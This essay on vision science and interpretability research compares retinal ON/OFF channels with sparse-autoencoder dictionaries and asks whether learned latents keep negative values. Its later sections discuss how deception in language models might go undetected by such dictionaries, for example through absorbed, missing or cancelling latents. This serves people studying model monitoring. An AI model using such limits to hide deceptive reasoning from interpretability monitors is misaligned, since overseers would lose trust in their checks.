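Disabling one channel is a poor test of the efficiency argument, though. The models compare an ON/OFF pair with a different eye whose cells have the resting rates and thresholds that suit them best, whereas the drug experiments compare an intact eye with a damaged one. The monkey's brain developed with both channels, so it had no need to become good at using decreases in one channel's firing. An animal that had evolved with a single channel and a high resting rate might detect bright spots perfectly well.

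### What bright stimuli look like without the ON channel

Monkeys given APB can still see bright stimuli. In four experiments reported in *Effects of ON channel blockade* (Dolan and Schiller, 1994), these stimuli looked dimmer to the monkeys, but not by enough to explain how much harder they had become to detect. The drug therefore does more than reduce the apparent brightness of everything brighter than the background.

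With one channel compromised, the brightness of a patch still depended mainly on its contrast with its immediate surroundings. The processes that make a grey square look lighter on black than on white kept working.

In another of the four experiments, Dolan and Schiller tested what makes a stimulus an increment. A spot can become brighter than its surroundings because the spot brightens, or because the background dims while the spot stays the same. The first case involves an increase over time at the spot, and the second involves only a difference across space. They found that the ON channel selectively carries both kinds of information. They also tested gradual increases in light, in case the two channels specialise in slow changes, and found that APB impaired detection of gradual and sudden increases about equally.

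According to Westheimer, many other abilities suffered only mildly, including flicker detection, visual sharpness, stereoscopic vision and judging the orientation of a grating (a pattern of light and dark bars). A likely reason is that a grating has as many dark bars as bright ones, so the OFF channel alone can carry its spacing and tilt. A test built from such patterns could easily miss the loss of a channel, because the deficit is obvious only when the stimulus differs from the background in one direction, lighter or darker.

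### How clean the lesion is

These conclusions assume that APB does not affect the OFF channel, which is only approximately true. *Blocking Retinal Chloride Co-Transporters KCC2 and NKCC* reports recordings from three neurons in a part of the rat brain that responds to moving images, with no significant change in the response to a light going off but a moderate fall in responses to moving dark edges. Three cells are weak evidence. An effect of that size could not explain the monkeys' results, since the monkeys detected dark spots normally, but it could matter for more delicate comparisons.

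APB also blocks only the ON channel, so it can't show whether blocking the OFF channel would leave the detection of bright spots intact, as it should if the two channels divide the work by sign. Researchers can test both channels in fruit flies because they can genetically switch off chosen cell types. According to *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, blocking the output of L1 cells reduced the responses of motion-sensitive neurons to brightening, and blocking the output of L2 cells reduced their responses to dimming. Later tests on walking flies confirmed the pattern in behaviour. Two other cell types, L3 and L4, also contribute, so the fly's channels don't correspond to single cell types either.

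### Night vision and inherited loss of ON signals

APB has a different effect in the dark, when monkeys rely on rods, the photoreceptors of night vision. *Evidence for only depolarizing rod bipolar cells in the primate retina* (Dolan and Schiller, 1989) reports that dark-adapted monkeys given APB stopped responding to both bright and dark spots.

In night vision, APB removes both the ON and OFF signals because of how rods are wired. A cone passes its signal to both ON and OFF bipolar cells, but rods in most mammals signal mainly to a single type, the rod bipolar cell, which is an ON cell. The signal splits later, at the AII amacrine cell, which receives the rod bipolar cell's output, excites the ON side through an electrical junction and inhibits the OFF side through an ordinary synapse. When the light dims, this inhibition weakens and OFF ganglion cells fire more. The OFF signal therefore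 depends on the same mGluR6 receptors as the ON signal, so having two output channels gives no protection against a fault in the stage that feeds them.

Dolan and Schiller inferred this wiring from behaviour, assuming that APB affects rod bipolar cells in the same way as cone bipolar cells. Anatomical studies and electrical recordings have since confirmed the route through the AII cell.

Some people are born with a similar loss. In complete congenital stationary night blindness, a mutation disables part of the machinery that ON bipolar cells use to respond to glutamate. Westheimer describes the form that involves the gene NYX. Patients have no rod vision, because the rods' signals have no other route, and their daylight vision is impaired because the ON bipolar cells of the cones also fail. The eye's electrical response to a flash looks much as it does under APB. The photoreceptors respond,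 but the later wave that comes mainly from ON bipolar cells is missing.

In the incomplete form of the disorder, by contrast, the fault is in a calcium channel that seems to help rods release glutamate, which puts the fault before the ON/OFF split. Some, but not all, patients with this form have fully working cone vision.

The X-linked disorder includes both forms. According to the US National Institutes of Health, its symptoms include poor vision in dim light, sensitivity to bright light, reduced sharpness, severe short-sightedness, involuntary eye movements and eyes that point in different directions. Colour vision is typically normal.

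People without ON signals can see by day, even though the monkeys did badly with bright spots. Everyday scenes are easier to see than an isolated spot. A white cup on a table has a border with a darker side, which can drive OFF cells, and each time the eyes move, the cup's image leaves some receptive fields, which then become darker. The patients have also had their whole lives to adapt, while the monkeys had the drug for a few hours at most.

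Results from patients are harder to interpret than results from monkeys given APB. Patients' short-sightedness and unsteady eyes reduce sharpness regardless of how the bipolar cells work, and a visual cortex that has never received ON signals may have developed differently. APB experiments avoid these problems because each monkey can be compared with itself before and after the drug. But patients show which losses persist after decades of practice, including loss of rod vision.

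Losing a channel may also create a false signal. A November 2025 article on Neuroscience News' *night blindness* page describes mice that lack TRPM1, the ion channel that lets ON bipolar cells respond to light. Losing TRPM1 is enough to cause persistent rhythmic activity in the retina, which also occurs in retinitis pigmentosa, a disease that destroys photoreceptors. The brain has to cope with this activity as well as the missing signal, so some of the impairment in inherited cases could come from noise in the remaining channels.

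### Two ways to handle a single photon

Vision in very dim light shows how a channel's threshold affects what can be inferred when the channel gives no signal. A rod can respond to a single photon, but rods and the cells after them also produce spurious signals in total darkness. Any cell that collects signals from thousands of rods receives both kinds.

*Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* describes how the two channels of the primate retina handle these responses differently. The OFF channel is linear. Its ganglion cells fire steadily in the dark, and light causes gaps in the firing that grow in proportion to the number of photons. The ON channel has a threshold at its last synapse, between the ON cone bipolar cell and the ganglion cell, and passes a signal only when two or more photon responses arrive at about the same time from a pool of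 roughly 1,000 rods.

As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose that events follow a Poisson distribution and that noise produces an average of 0.1 false events in one pool during the brief period in which events can combine.

| What is present | Average events | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Noise and a very dim flash | 1.1 | 66.7% | 30.1% |
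| Noise and a brighter flash | 3.1 | 95.5% | 81.5% |

Requiring two events instead of one cuts false alarms about 20-fold but raises the share of very dim flashes missed from 33% to 70%. The loss is much smaller for the brighter flash because it usually produces several events.

Ala-Laurila and Rieke estimated that the ON channel's threshold removes up to 90% of the single-photon responses and false events that reach it. In their model, the threshold means that a flash has to be about 40% stronger to be detected correctly three times out of four, but it also cuts the rate of false alarms more than 30-fold. The threshold also delays the signal. In recordings, ON ganglion cells reached 75% correct when about three photons were absorbed across some 4,000 rods, and OFF cells did so at about two.

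An ON cell's silence in the dark is therefore weak evidence that no photon arrived, because the cell also stays silent after most single photons. The OFF cell misses fewer photons, but its steady firing has chance gaps that can be mistaken for a response to one.

The ON threshold matters only near total darkness. A background that activates an average of one rod in each pool of 1,000 removes it, and the cell then fires continuously. This is consistent with the nearly linear ON responses in starlight that Brinkman and colleagues set out to explain. It differs from older work in anaesthetised cats, where both ON and OFF cells fire spontaneously in the dark. The difference could come from the anaesthetic, the species, or the removal of the primate and mouse retinas from the eye.

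### Which channel people use at the limit of vision

Nobody can give APB to human volunteers to find out which channel they use, so Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024), in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, looked for a sign of the ON threshold in what people can see. In a detection task, only one of two intervals contained a dim flash, and observers had to pick that interval. In a discrimination task, both intervals contained a flash, and observers had to pick the brighter one. For each task, the researchers measured how much extra light observers needed to be right 75% of the time.

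If the visual system is linear, detecting a flash should be easier than telling apart two flashes of different strengths. The number of photons in a flash varies from one presentation to the next, and varies more for stronger flashes, so the same difference in strength becomes harder to notice as both flashes get brighter.

A threshold can reverse this. Suppose noise contributes two events on average and the system ignores anything below six. A flash in the dark must then add about four events before it has much effect. If both intervals already contain a flash of that size, the signal in each is at the threshold, and a smaller addition to one of them can be detected. A graph of the extra light needed against the strength of the weaker flash therefore has a dip that a linear system would not produce.

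Kilpeläinen and colleagues first applied the two tasks to recordings from primate retinas, using a computer to make the best possible choice from each cell's spikes. The dip appeared in the 54 ON cells but not in the 11 OFF cells. On average, ON cells needed 6.7 absorbed photons to detect a flash in darkness and OFF cells needed 4.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ON cells discriminated between flashes almost as well as random variation in the light allows, and the OFF cells did significantly worse.

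All five human observers discriminated better than they detected, and their results showed the dip. Their discrimination was slightly worse than that of the ON cells but better than that of the OFF cells. The dip appeared at higher intensities than in the ON cells, and a model could reproduce this shift only by adding another threshold somewhere in the brain.

The dip alone would not identify the ON channel, since a threshold in the brain could also produce a dip from a linear input. People also outperformed the OFF cells, which is better evidence, although the flash covered about twice the area of one cell's receptive field and observers may have combined several cells. The argument is most convincing together with earlier work in which researchers genetically altered the sensitivity of the ON channel in mice. The animals' ability to detect dim flashes followed their ON cells even when their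 OFF cells carried enough information to do better.

That mouse result matches the effect of APB in daylight. Kilpeläinen and colleagues conclude that, at least at the limit of vision, a rise in firing drives the cortex and behaviour more effectively than a fall does. A fall in an active channel's firing can carry accurate information that the animal doesn't use.

The threshold also bears on the old question of whether people can see a single photon. If perception depends on the ON channel and that channel needs at least two photons, they can't. An earlier experiment with a single-photon light source reported that people can see one. Kilpeläinen and colleagues object that the effect was small and only marginally significant, and that performance did not exceed chance in their own near-identical experiments, which had more trials. Those experiments were still in preparation when they wrote,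 so the case against single-photon vision rested mainly on the retinal threshold and the dip.

### Missing photons

To detect a shadow, an observer must instead notice that photons are missing. In *Retinal OFF ganglion cells allow detection of quantal shadows at starlight* (2022), Westö and colleagues studied the faintest possible shadows, which they call quantal shadows. They recorded from the most sensitive ON and OFF cells of the mouse retina and compared the recordings with mouse behaviour. The mice could detect a shadow when only a few photons were missing across thousands of rods, and this ability relied on the OFF channel. Kilpeläinen and colleagues note that the equivalent test has not yet been done on humans.

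So the same animal uses its ON cells to detect the faintest lights and its OFF cells to detect the faintest shadows. In both cases, the channel whose firing increases guides behaviour.

Unlike a flash, a shadow can remove only the light that is already there, so no shadow is possible in total darkness. If the background delivers an average of one photon in the relevant time and area, no photons will arrive 37% of the time even without a shadow. With an average of five photons this happens 0.7% of the time, and with ten about once in 22,000. Even with a perfect detector, missing photons are therefore weak evidence of a shadow unless the background normally delivers several.

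### A response to a flash that never came

Detecting a shadow means detecting a fall in light. A different kind of absence occurs when an expected event does not happen and the light stays the same.

Schwartz, Harris and colleagues (2007), in *Detection and prediction of periodic patterns by the retina*, showed salamander and mouse retinas a rapid, regular series of flashes and then stopped. Some ganglion cells fired a burst shortly after the next flash was due. This burst is called the omitted-stimulus response.

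When the flashes were further apart, the burst came correspondingly later, so its timing depended on the rhythm of the whole series. A delayed reaction to the last flash would have come at a fixed time after that flash.

An ordinary OFF response cannot account for this either. In follow-up experiments on salamanders, Schwartz and Berry used a series of brief dark flashes on a lighter background. When they left one out, the background stayed light, so an OFF cell had no dimming to signal at that moment. The response also needed ON bipolar cells, so the signal for a missing dark flash came through the ON channel.

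Schwartz and Berry suggest a fairly simple mechanism, in which ON bipolar cells resonate. A regular series of flashes would set up an oscillation that continues briefly after the flashes stop, much as a swing keeps moving after the last push. The ganglion cell would respond to the part of the cycle that the next flash would normally have cancelled, so the retina would not need to represent a prediction.

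Still, the circuit needs a trace of recent events that makes the next one predictable, which a plain ON/OFF pair lacks. A shadow is a drop from the current background level, whereas an omitted flash is a departure from a pattern in time. Without the earlier flashes, the same steady light would produce no burst.

### Where ON and OFF are not mirror images

The ON and OFF channels differ in more than sign, although the lesion results alone might suggest otherwise. They handle single photons differently, and Ichinose and Habib collect many other differences. In one pair of matching ganglion cell types, the ON cells have larger receptive fields than the OFF cells and give briefer responses. In another pair, the ON cells have smaller fields and longer responses. A third pair is nearly symmetrical. Because the differences vary between types, they probably arise from the inputs to each type of ganglion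 cell and not from the receptors that first split the signal.

Responses in the cortex generally favour dark stimuli over light ones. OFF signals arrive faster in cats, and *Dynamics of Contrast Decrement and Increment Responses in Human Visual Cortex* lists further advantages, drawn mostly from cats and monkeys. OFF ganglion cells are more numerous, have smaller receptive fields and drive the cortex more strongly. These advantages may explain why people see finer detail in dark patterns than in light ones. Efficient coding predicts the surplus of OFF cells for natural images. But large, long-lasting stimuli produce stronger ON responses in the cortex, while small, fast ones produce stronger OFF responses.

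A cell's sign can change. *Retinal Ganglion Cells Can Rapidly Change Polarity from Off to On* describes ganglion cells that normally respond to dimming but respond to brightening after a sudden shift of the image in the outer part of the visual field. APB prevented the switch in all three cells tested. This indicates that the cells receive input from both ON and OFF bipolar cells, and that the shift changes which input dominates. Anyone who labelled such a cell from its usual behaviour would misread its firing after the shift.

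Chick retinas differ most from the mammalian arrangement. In *Birds multiplex spectral and temporal visual information via retinal On- and Off-channels*, Seifert, Roberts and colleagues (2023) recorded from 3,987 retinal cells of 14 chicks and sorted nearly all of them into 22 groups by their responses to flashes, flicker and colour. Groups that responded to both brightening and dimming contained 67% of the cells. Another 26% responded mainly to brightening and under 5% mainly to dimming, and no group responded to dimming alone.

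When such a cell fires, the burst alone does not show whether the light went up or down. In chicks, however, the OFF input comes from fast circuits that mostly ignore colour, while the ON input comes from slower circuits that carry most of the colour information. One example cell gave a short burst when the light went off and a sustained response when it came on. The brain could in principle use such timing differences to tell the two apart, but the recordings cannot show that it does.

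The exact proportions are uncertain because the electrode array recorded cleanly from only about 1% of the ganglion cells lying over it, and some types may be easier to record than others. Some of the recorded cells may also have been local cells that send nothing to the brain, though at least 87% appeared to be ganglion cells. But mixed cells also make up about a third of the sample from young zebrafish and predominate in salamanders and turtles, whereas separate ON and OFF cells predominate in mice and humans. The clean division that APB reveals in monkeys may therefore be specific to mammals, and much of the theory of ON/OFF splitting was built to explain that division.

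## Experiments on dictionaries: do learned features keep the negative side?

Like the retina in efficient coding theory, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) must represent a signal accurately while keeping its total activity low. Researchers can train SAEs under different rules and check whether each learned dictionary keeps both sides of a signed quantity or only one.

### Where the ban on negative values comes from

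In October 2025, Zhu and colleagues derived the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK rules from a single calculation. For a latent with inner value u, the calculation looks for the strength z that minimises

½(z − u)² + penalty(z), subject to z ≥ 0

The first term keeps z close to u, the penalty reduces activity, and the constraint z ≥ 0 rules out negative strengths. The resulting rule depends on the penalty.

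| Rule | Penalty | Resulting strength |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | λz | u − λ if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
| JumpReLU | λ for any nonzero strength | u if u is at least √(2λ), otherwise 0 |
| TopK | None, but at most k latents may be active | u if it is positive and among the k largest, otherwise 0 |

For ReLU, setting the derivative z − u + λ to zero gives z = u − λ. In a trained SAE, the encoder's learned bias takes the place of λ. For JumpReLU, the penalty is λ for every nonzero z, so the minimum is either at z = u, where the loss is λ, or at z = 0, where the loss is u²/2. Keeping u gives the lower loss when u exceeds √(2λ).

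Suppose λ is 0.5, which puts the JumpReLU threshold at 1. An inner value of 3 becomes 2.5 under ReLU and stays at 3 under JumpReLU. An inner value of −3 becomes 0 under both, because 0 is the closest strength the ban allows. Without the ban, the same two penalties would give −2.5 and −3 instead.

TopK would drop most negative values even without an explicit ban. It ranks an inner value of −10 below one of 0.1, and because k is much smaller than the number of latents, there are nearly always enough positive values to fill the k places.

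The rest of the encoder comes from an older family of algorithms that find sparse strengths in steps. Each step moves the strengths towards a better reconstruction and then applies the rule. Zhu and colleagues derive a standard SAE encoder by starting with every strength at zero, taking one step, and replacing the fixed weights in that step with learned ones.

This derivation shows that latents can be sparse without being one-sided. Sparsity comes from the penalty, while the separate ban on negative activations restricts each component to one direction, so a two-sided concept either takes up two opposite latents or loses a side.

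In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data with a known right answer. They mixed 128 signed quantities into lists of 512 numbers. Each quantity was zero 95% of the time, and its negative values were rarer and usually smaller than its positive ones. They trained gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent is active separately from its strength, so that the sparsity penalty does not shrink the strengths of active latents.

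Each slope below is the multiplier that best fits the dictionary's estimates to the true values. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope near 0 means the estimates are nearly useless.

| Dictionary | Latents | Slope for positive values | Slope for negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 128 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| One-sided | 256 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Signed | 128 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

With one latent per quantity, the one-sided dictionary captured part of the positive side and almost none of the negative side. With two latents per quantity, it recovered both sides. The signed dictionary recovered both sides with one latent per quantity, and its reconstruction error was within 0.1% of the two-latent one-sided dictionary's.

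So a one-sided dictionary can keep the negative side if it has enough latents. But every quantity in this test was designed to have two sides, so the test can't show how common such quantities are in a language model.

### Antipodal latents in language models

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many antipodal latents among dense latents, which are active unusually often (on 10% to 50% of tokens). Some researchers had suspected that dense latents were a by-product of training.

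To look for opposites, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i a score based on its similarity to every other latent j:

s(i) = the largest value, over all j, of cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j)

A cosine of −1 means that two sets of weights point in exactly opposite directions. If both cosines are −1, their product is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but in a separate check, scores approached 1 only for opposites.

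In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, most of the latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2, in different layers, and with both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether dense latents reflect something in the language model. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. This suggests that the language model itself uses the dense latents' directions on a large share of tokens.

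Sun and colleagues also found that the antipodal pairs disappear when an SAE can use negative values, according to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026). The directions therefore come from the language model, and the ban on negative values causes the SAE to split each one in two.

The two latents in a pair may not represent opposite concepts. Some dense latents track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, and others regulate how uncertain the model's next prediction is. In one pair, one latent was active on words that carry much of the meaning, and the other on proper nouns and words such as "the" and "in".

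In the middle layers, what a pair represents seems to depend on the document. One pair appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent of a pair by adding its direction to the activations. They then asked another language model whether the continuation was more like the example texts for that latent or those for the other latent in the pair.

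For the eleven pairs that responded best to steering, the judge found the answer unclear 2% to 5% of the time when the examples came from the same document, and 53% to 80% of the time when they came from other documents. The two latents in a pair may therefore work as temporary labels for whatever topics a document contrasts. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that each latent has a fixed but abstract meaning that is hard to put into words, and they explained fewer than half of the dense latents overall. In either case, nobody could give such a pair reliable labels like "deceptive" and "candid".

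### When an optimal dictionary uses two latents

In June 2026, Dorrell published a theory of why some quantities get a pair of latents and others get only one. It describes an ideal dictionary that minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on total strength, using latents that cannot take negative values. For data that vary along a single line, Dorrell proved that an optimal dictionary never needs more than two latents, however unevenly the data are spread, and that if it uses two, they point in exactly opposite directions.

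When the penalty is small, the optimal dictionary uses one latent if more than half of the data lie at an extreme value of the variable, such as its minimum, and two otherwise.

The decoder adds a constant to every reconstruction, and training does not penalize this constant, so training can put the zero point anywhere. Total strength then depends on how far the data lie from that point, and the point with the smallest average distance is the median. If more than half of the data sit at the minimum, the median is the minimum, and all other values lie above it.

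A variable with values of 0, 1 and 2 illustrates this. The last two columns give the average total strength for two possible zero points.

| Data at 0 | Data at 1 | Data at 2 | Zero point at 0 (one latent) | Zero point at 1 (two latents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the lowest-loss dictionary has one latent that measures the distance above 0. In the second row, it has one latent for values above 1 and another for values below 1. Since at most half of the data can lie on either side of the median, neither latent in a pair should be active more than half the time. This matches the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied.

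The median also affects what a zero reading means. In the second row, both latents are inactive when the variable is 1, and one is active when the variable is at its true minimum. For a quantity like this, zero readings from both latents therefore indicate a typical value rather than an absence.

Dorrell adapted some of the mathematics from work with Latham and Whittington that predicted ON/OFF splitting for dense neural codes but not for sparse ones. For a single variable, the threshold at one half marks the boundary between these two cases.

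A variable can be rarely nonzero and still need two latents. Suppose it is −1 in 1% of cases, 0 in 98% and +1 in 1%. The median, 0, is not an extreme value, so the optimal dictionary has a latent for each side, each active in only 1% of cases. Wieciech and colleagues used quantities of this kind in their artificial test, and the one-sided dictionary recovered both sides when it had two latents for each quantity.

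The condition suggests that deception would get a single latent if most text involves no deception and the language model represents nothing lower than "no deception" along that direction, although Dorrell does not draw this inference. In that case, an opposing latent would probably appear only if somebody built one, for example by training on labelled texts.

If the model instead represents deception and candour as two ends of one line, with ordinary text in the middle, the theory predicts a pair of latents, one for each end. The candour latent could still be missing in practice. With a larger penalty, an ideal dictionary has no active latents for data within a distance λ of its zero point, so mild candour would not activate one. Real dictionaries also have a limited number of latents, and in the artificial test the rarer and weaker side disappeared.

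This inference is tentative because the exact condition applies to a single line of data and an ideal dictionary. Real activations combine many concepts at once, and a standard SAE encoder only approximates the best strengths.

Dorrell's theory also covers another way for a latent to be inactive while its concept is present. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when some other latent is active. If one latent represented dogs and another labradors, the labrador latent would break this condition. Training can fix this by making the dog latent inactive on labradors, an effect called absorption. In a known example, a latent for words that start with S is not active on the word "short". A general deception latent could also be inactive on a kind of lie that has its own latent.

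Dorrell checked the condition on about 3,700 frequently active latents from an SAE for GPT-2. No pair of latents violated it on web text like the training data, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The way latents divide up concepts can therefore fail to fit other kinds of text, which matters to anyone who uses a dictionary trained on web pages to monitor something else.

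### AbsTopK: allowing negative strengths

Zhu and colleagues propose dropping the ban on negative values. Their design, AbsTopK, keeps the k inner values with the largest magnitude. With k = 2 and inner values of 5, −4, 3 and 0.5, TopK keeps 5 and 3, while AbsTopK keeps 5 and −4. AbsTopK still sets some latents to zero, including the one with value 3.

The experiments compared AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries trained on four small language models, the largest with about 4 billion parameters. AbsTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately than the other two at most levels of sparsity. One latent, shown as an illustration, is positive for the word "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

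In the safety experiment, Zhu and colleagues steered the model by fixing a chosen latent at a constant value while the model answered the harmful requests in HarmBench, a benchmark where higher scores mean safer behaviour. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to measure how much general ability each method preserved.

The strongest competing method was difference-in-means, which needs labelled examples. It takes the average activations on texts that involve a concept, subtracts the average on texts that do not, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations.

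| Model and layer | Test | No steering | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
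| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK did better than both one-sided dictionaries in every row. Difference-in-means had the highest HarmBench score in three of the four settings, and AbsTopK had the highest MMLU score in three and tied in the fourth. The gaps between the two are at most one point, and the table gives no error bars, so they are best treated as equal. Matching difference-in-means is a good result for AbsTopK, which learns its directions without labels.

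These results show how well a latent can change a model's behaviour, but they don't show how well its value detects what the model is doing. Researchers can steer with negative values even in an ordinary one-sided dictionary, whose encoder never produces them. For example, setting a latent to −5 pushes the activations backwards along its direction.

In another test, closer to detection, Zhu and colleagues picked the latents that differed most between two groups of texts and trained a small classifier on them. The tasks included recognising professions, sentiment, languages and topics. AbsTopK scored highest in six of the eight combinations of model and layer and lowest in the other two. In one layer of Gemma, for example, it scored 0.76, against 0.73 for JumpReLU and 0.71 for TopK. These results suggest a modest advantage for ordinary topics, but none of the tasks involved deception or the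 absence of an expected concept.

Wieciech and colleagues later compared AbsTopK with a stronger one-sided design, the gated SAE. At one site in the language model Pythia-1B, with an average of 64 active latents per token, AbsTopK explained 66.6% of the variance in the activations and the gated SAE explained 71.1%. Allowing negative values in the gated SAE raised this to 74.1%. Negative values helped when the rest of the design stayed the same, but other design choices mattered about as much.

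### The Sign-Aware Gated SAE

Wieciech and colleagues published that signed version of the gated design, the Sign-Aware Gated SAE, in May 2026. Each latent has a dead zone around zero. An inner value inside the zone gives a strength of zero, a value above it gives a positive strength, and a value below it gives a negative strength along the same direction.

The argument for this design is that one signed latent can represent two opposite features. If a fraction p of a model's features come in exactly opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs only 1 − p/2 times as many latents as an unsigned one. Each signed latent adds three parameters to the roughly 2,000 that define its direction in the models tested. By this count, the signed design saves parameters once about 0.3% of features come in opposite pairs.

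The experiments compared signed dictionaries of 16,384 latents with one-sided gated dictionaries of twice that size. Both kinds were trained at three sites in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, and compared at an average of 64 active latents per token. The share of variance explained differed by at most about 2 percentage points in either direction. The share of dead latents, which are practically never active on any text, was 35 to 82 percentage points lower in the signed dictionaries.

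At one site in Pythia-1B, about 74% of the latents in the larger, one-sided dictionary were dead, compared with about 0.2% in the smaller, signed dictionary. This left about 8,600 working latents in the one-sided dictionary and about 16,350 in the signed one.

Some of this difference comes from the change in width, because larger dictionaries tend to have more dead latents. Compared with one-sided dictionaries of the same size, the signed ones had fewer dead latents at five of the six sites and more at the sixth. They explained clearly more variance at only two sites, both outputs of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately.

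The signed design's reconstructions broke down at one site in SmolLM3-3B when the dictionary had 32,768 latents. Wieciech and colleagues traced the failure to the stage of training when the edges of the dead zone start to change, and they prevented it by resetting those edges for dead latents.

The extra capacity came partly from latents that used both signs. In the smaller signed dictionaries, 8% to 77% of the latents, depending on the site, were active often enough in both directions for the researchers to measure each side.

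### Two-way effects

If a latent is active in both directions, pushing it up and down might have opposite effects on the model's output. Wieciech and colleagues tested 146 signed latents by setting each to seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and recording how the probabilities of all possible next tokens changed. Their score is the negative of the correlation between the changes at the two extremes. A score of 1 means exactly opposite effects, and a negative score means both pushes changed the output in similar ways.

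The signed latents averaged 0.83 overall. Site averages ranged from 0.92 to 0.97 across the three sites in Pythia-1B and from 0.52 to 0.80 in SmolLM3-3B. AbsTopK latents had similar scores, from 0.83 to 0.99. Pushing the activations back and forth along random directions gave scores between −0.49 and −0.35, because both pushes damaged the model's predictions. The high scores therefore would not arise from just any direction.

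They also took pairs of nearly opposite latents from one-sided gated dictionaries and drove the two in opposition. These pairs scored between −0.38 and −0.71, so two latents with roughly opposite directions don't necessarily work as the ON and OFF channels of one quantity.

In another experiment, Wieciech and colleagues tested detection on artificial sensor readings instead of a language model. They shifted 1,024 readings up or down along some direction and set each detector to a 1% false alarm rate. When the shifts followed directions from a trained signed dictionary, other signed dictionaries detected more than 99% of both upward and downward shifts, while one-sided dictionaries detected hardly any.

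This choice of directions favoured the signed design. When the shifts followed random directions or affected single sensors, every dictionary detected only about 1% to 2% of them, no better than the false alarm rate. A signed dictionary can therefore be excellent at detecting both increases and decreases along the directions it contains, but negative values do not help it detect a change that none of its latents represents.

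### A blinded audit of the two sides

The two sides of a latent can have opposite effects on the output without having opposite meanings. For example, pushing a latent up might make words about the sea more likely and words about tax less likely, and pushing it down might do the reverse. The latent would get a high score even though the sea is not the opposite of tax.

Wieciech and colleagues therefore checked the meanings directly. They sampled 150 latents that were active in both directions, 25 from each site. For each side of a latent, they collected 12 short passages, eight from the texts that activated that side most strongly and four from other texts that activated it. Two language models, which were not told which kind of dictionary or which side the passages came from, each described both sides. Each model then classified the two sides as opposites, on the same subject but not opposites,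 or unrelated, or left the case undecided.

The two judges agreed on 135 of the latents and found a clear opposition in only two of those (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 4.7%). One of the two separated concrete, countable nouns from abstract plural ones. In a control with 30 random pairings of sides from different latents, the rate was 0%, which is not significantly different from 1.5%.

| What the judges compared | Judged unrelated |
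|---|---|
| Two sides of a Sign-Aware Gated SAE latent | 64% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 59% |
| Two nearly opposite latents in a one-sided gated SAE | 63% |
| Sides from randomly paired latents | 65% |

By this measure, the two sides of a signed latent were no more closely related than sides picked at random.

The judges agreed only moderately, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent, they recognised a relation only 75% of the time. But they correctly labelled all four test cases with clear opposites, so they are unlikely to have missed enough opposites to explain a rate as low as 1.5%.

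A larger problem is that both judges could at least partly understand both sides of only 36% of the latents. The audit shows that oppositions people can name are rare, but some of the other latents may have opposite sides that are hard to describe.

The training objective helps explain the result. It rewards a dictionary for reconstructing activations with few latents, whether or not the latents make sense to people. Suppose that two features never occur together and are equally important, and that the cosine between their directions is c, which is zero or negative. If both have to share one latent, the share of their signal that the latent cannot capture is at least

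(1 + c) / 2

For exact opposites, c is −1 and nothing is lost. The loss is 25% at c = −0.5 and 50% for two features at right angles. Pairing opposite directions works best, but if latents are scarce, even a poor match can be better than leaving a feature out. Two features can also point in opposite directions inside a network without having opposite meanings.

These results limit what a negative reading can show. Suppose a signed latent is strongly positive on texts about deception and reads −2 on a new text. The model may be representing candour, but if the latent is like most of those in the audit, its negative side is more likely to respond to something unrelated, such as a style of formatting. Having two features share a latent could also hide deception. If deception contributed +3 on some text and the unrelated feature contributed −3, the latent would read zero. A dictionary with a separate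 latent for each feature could detect both.

The audit randomly sampled latents in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and did not specifically look for latents about deception or harm. One of those might have a meaningful negative side, but such latents are rare enough that anyone who wants to read a negative value as "honest" or "harmless" would first need to examine the texts that produce such values, as they would before trusting the label on the positive side.

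## Experiments on units and circuits that respond to a missing concept

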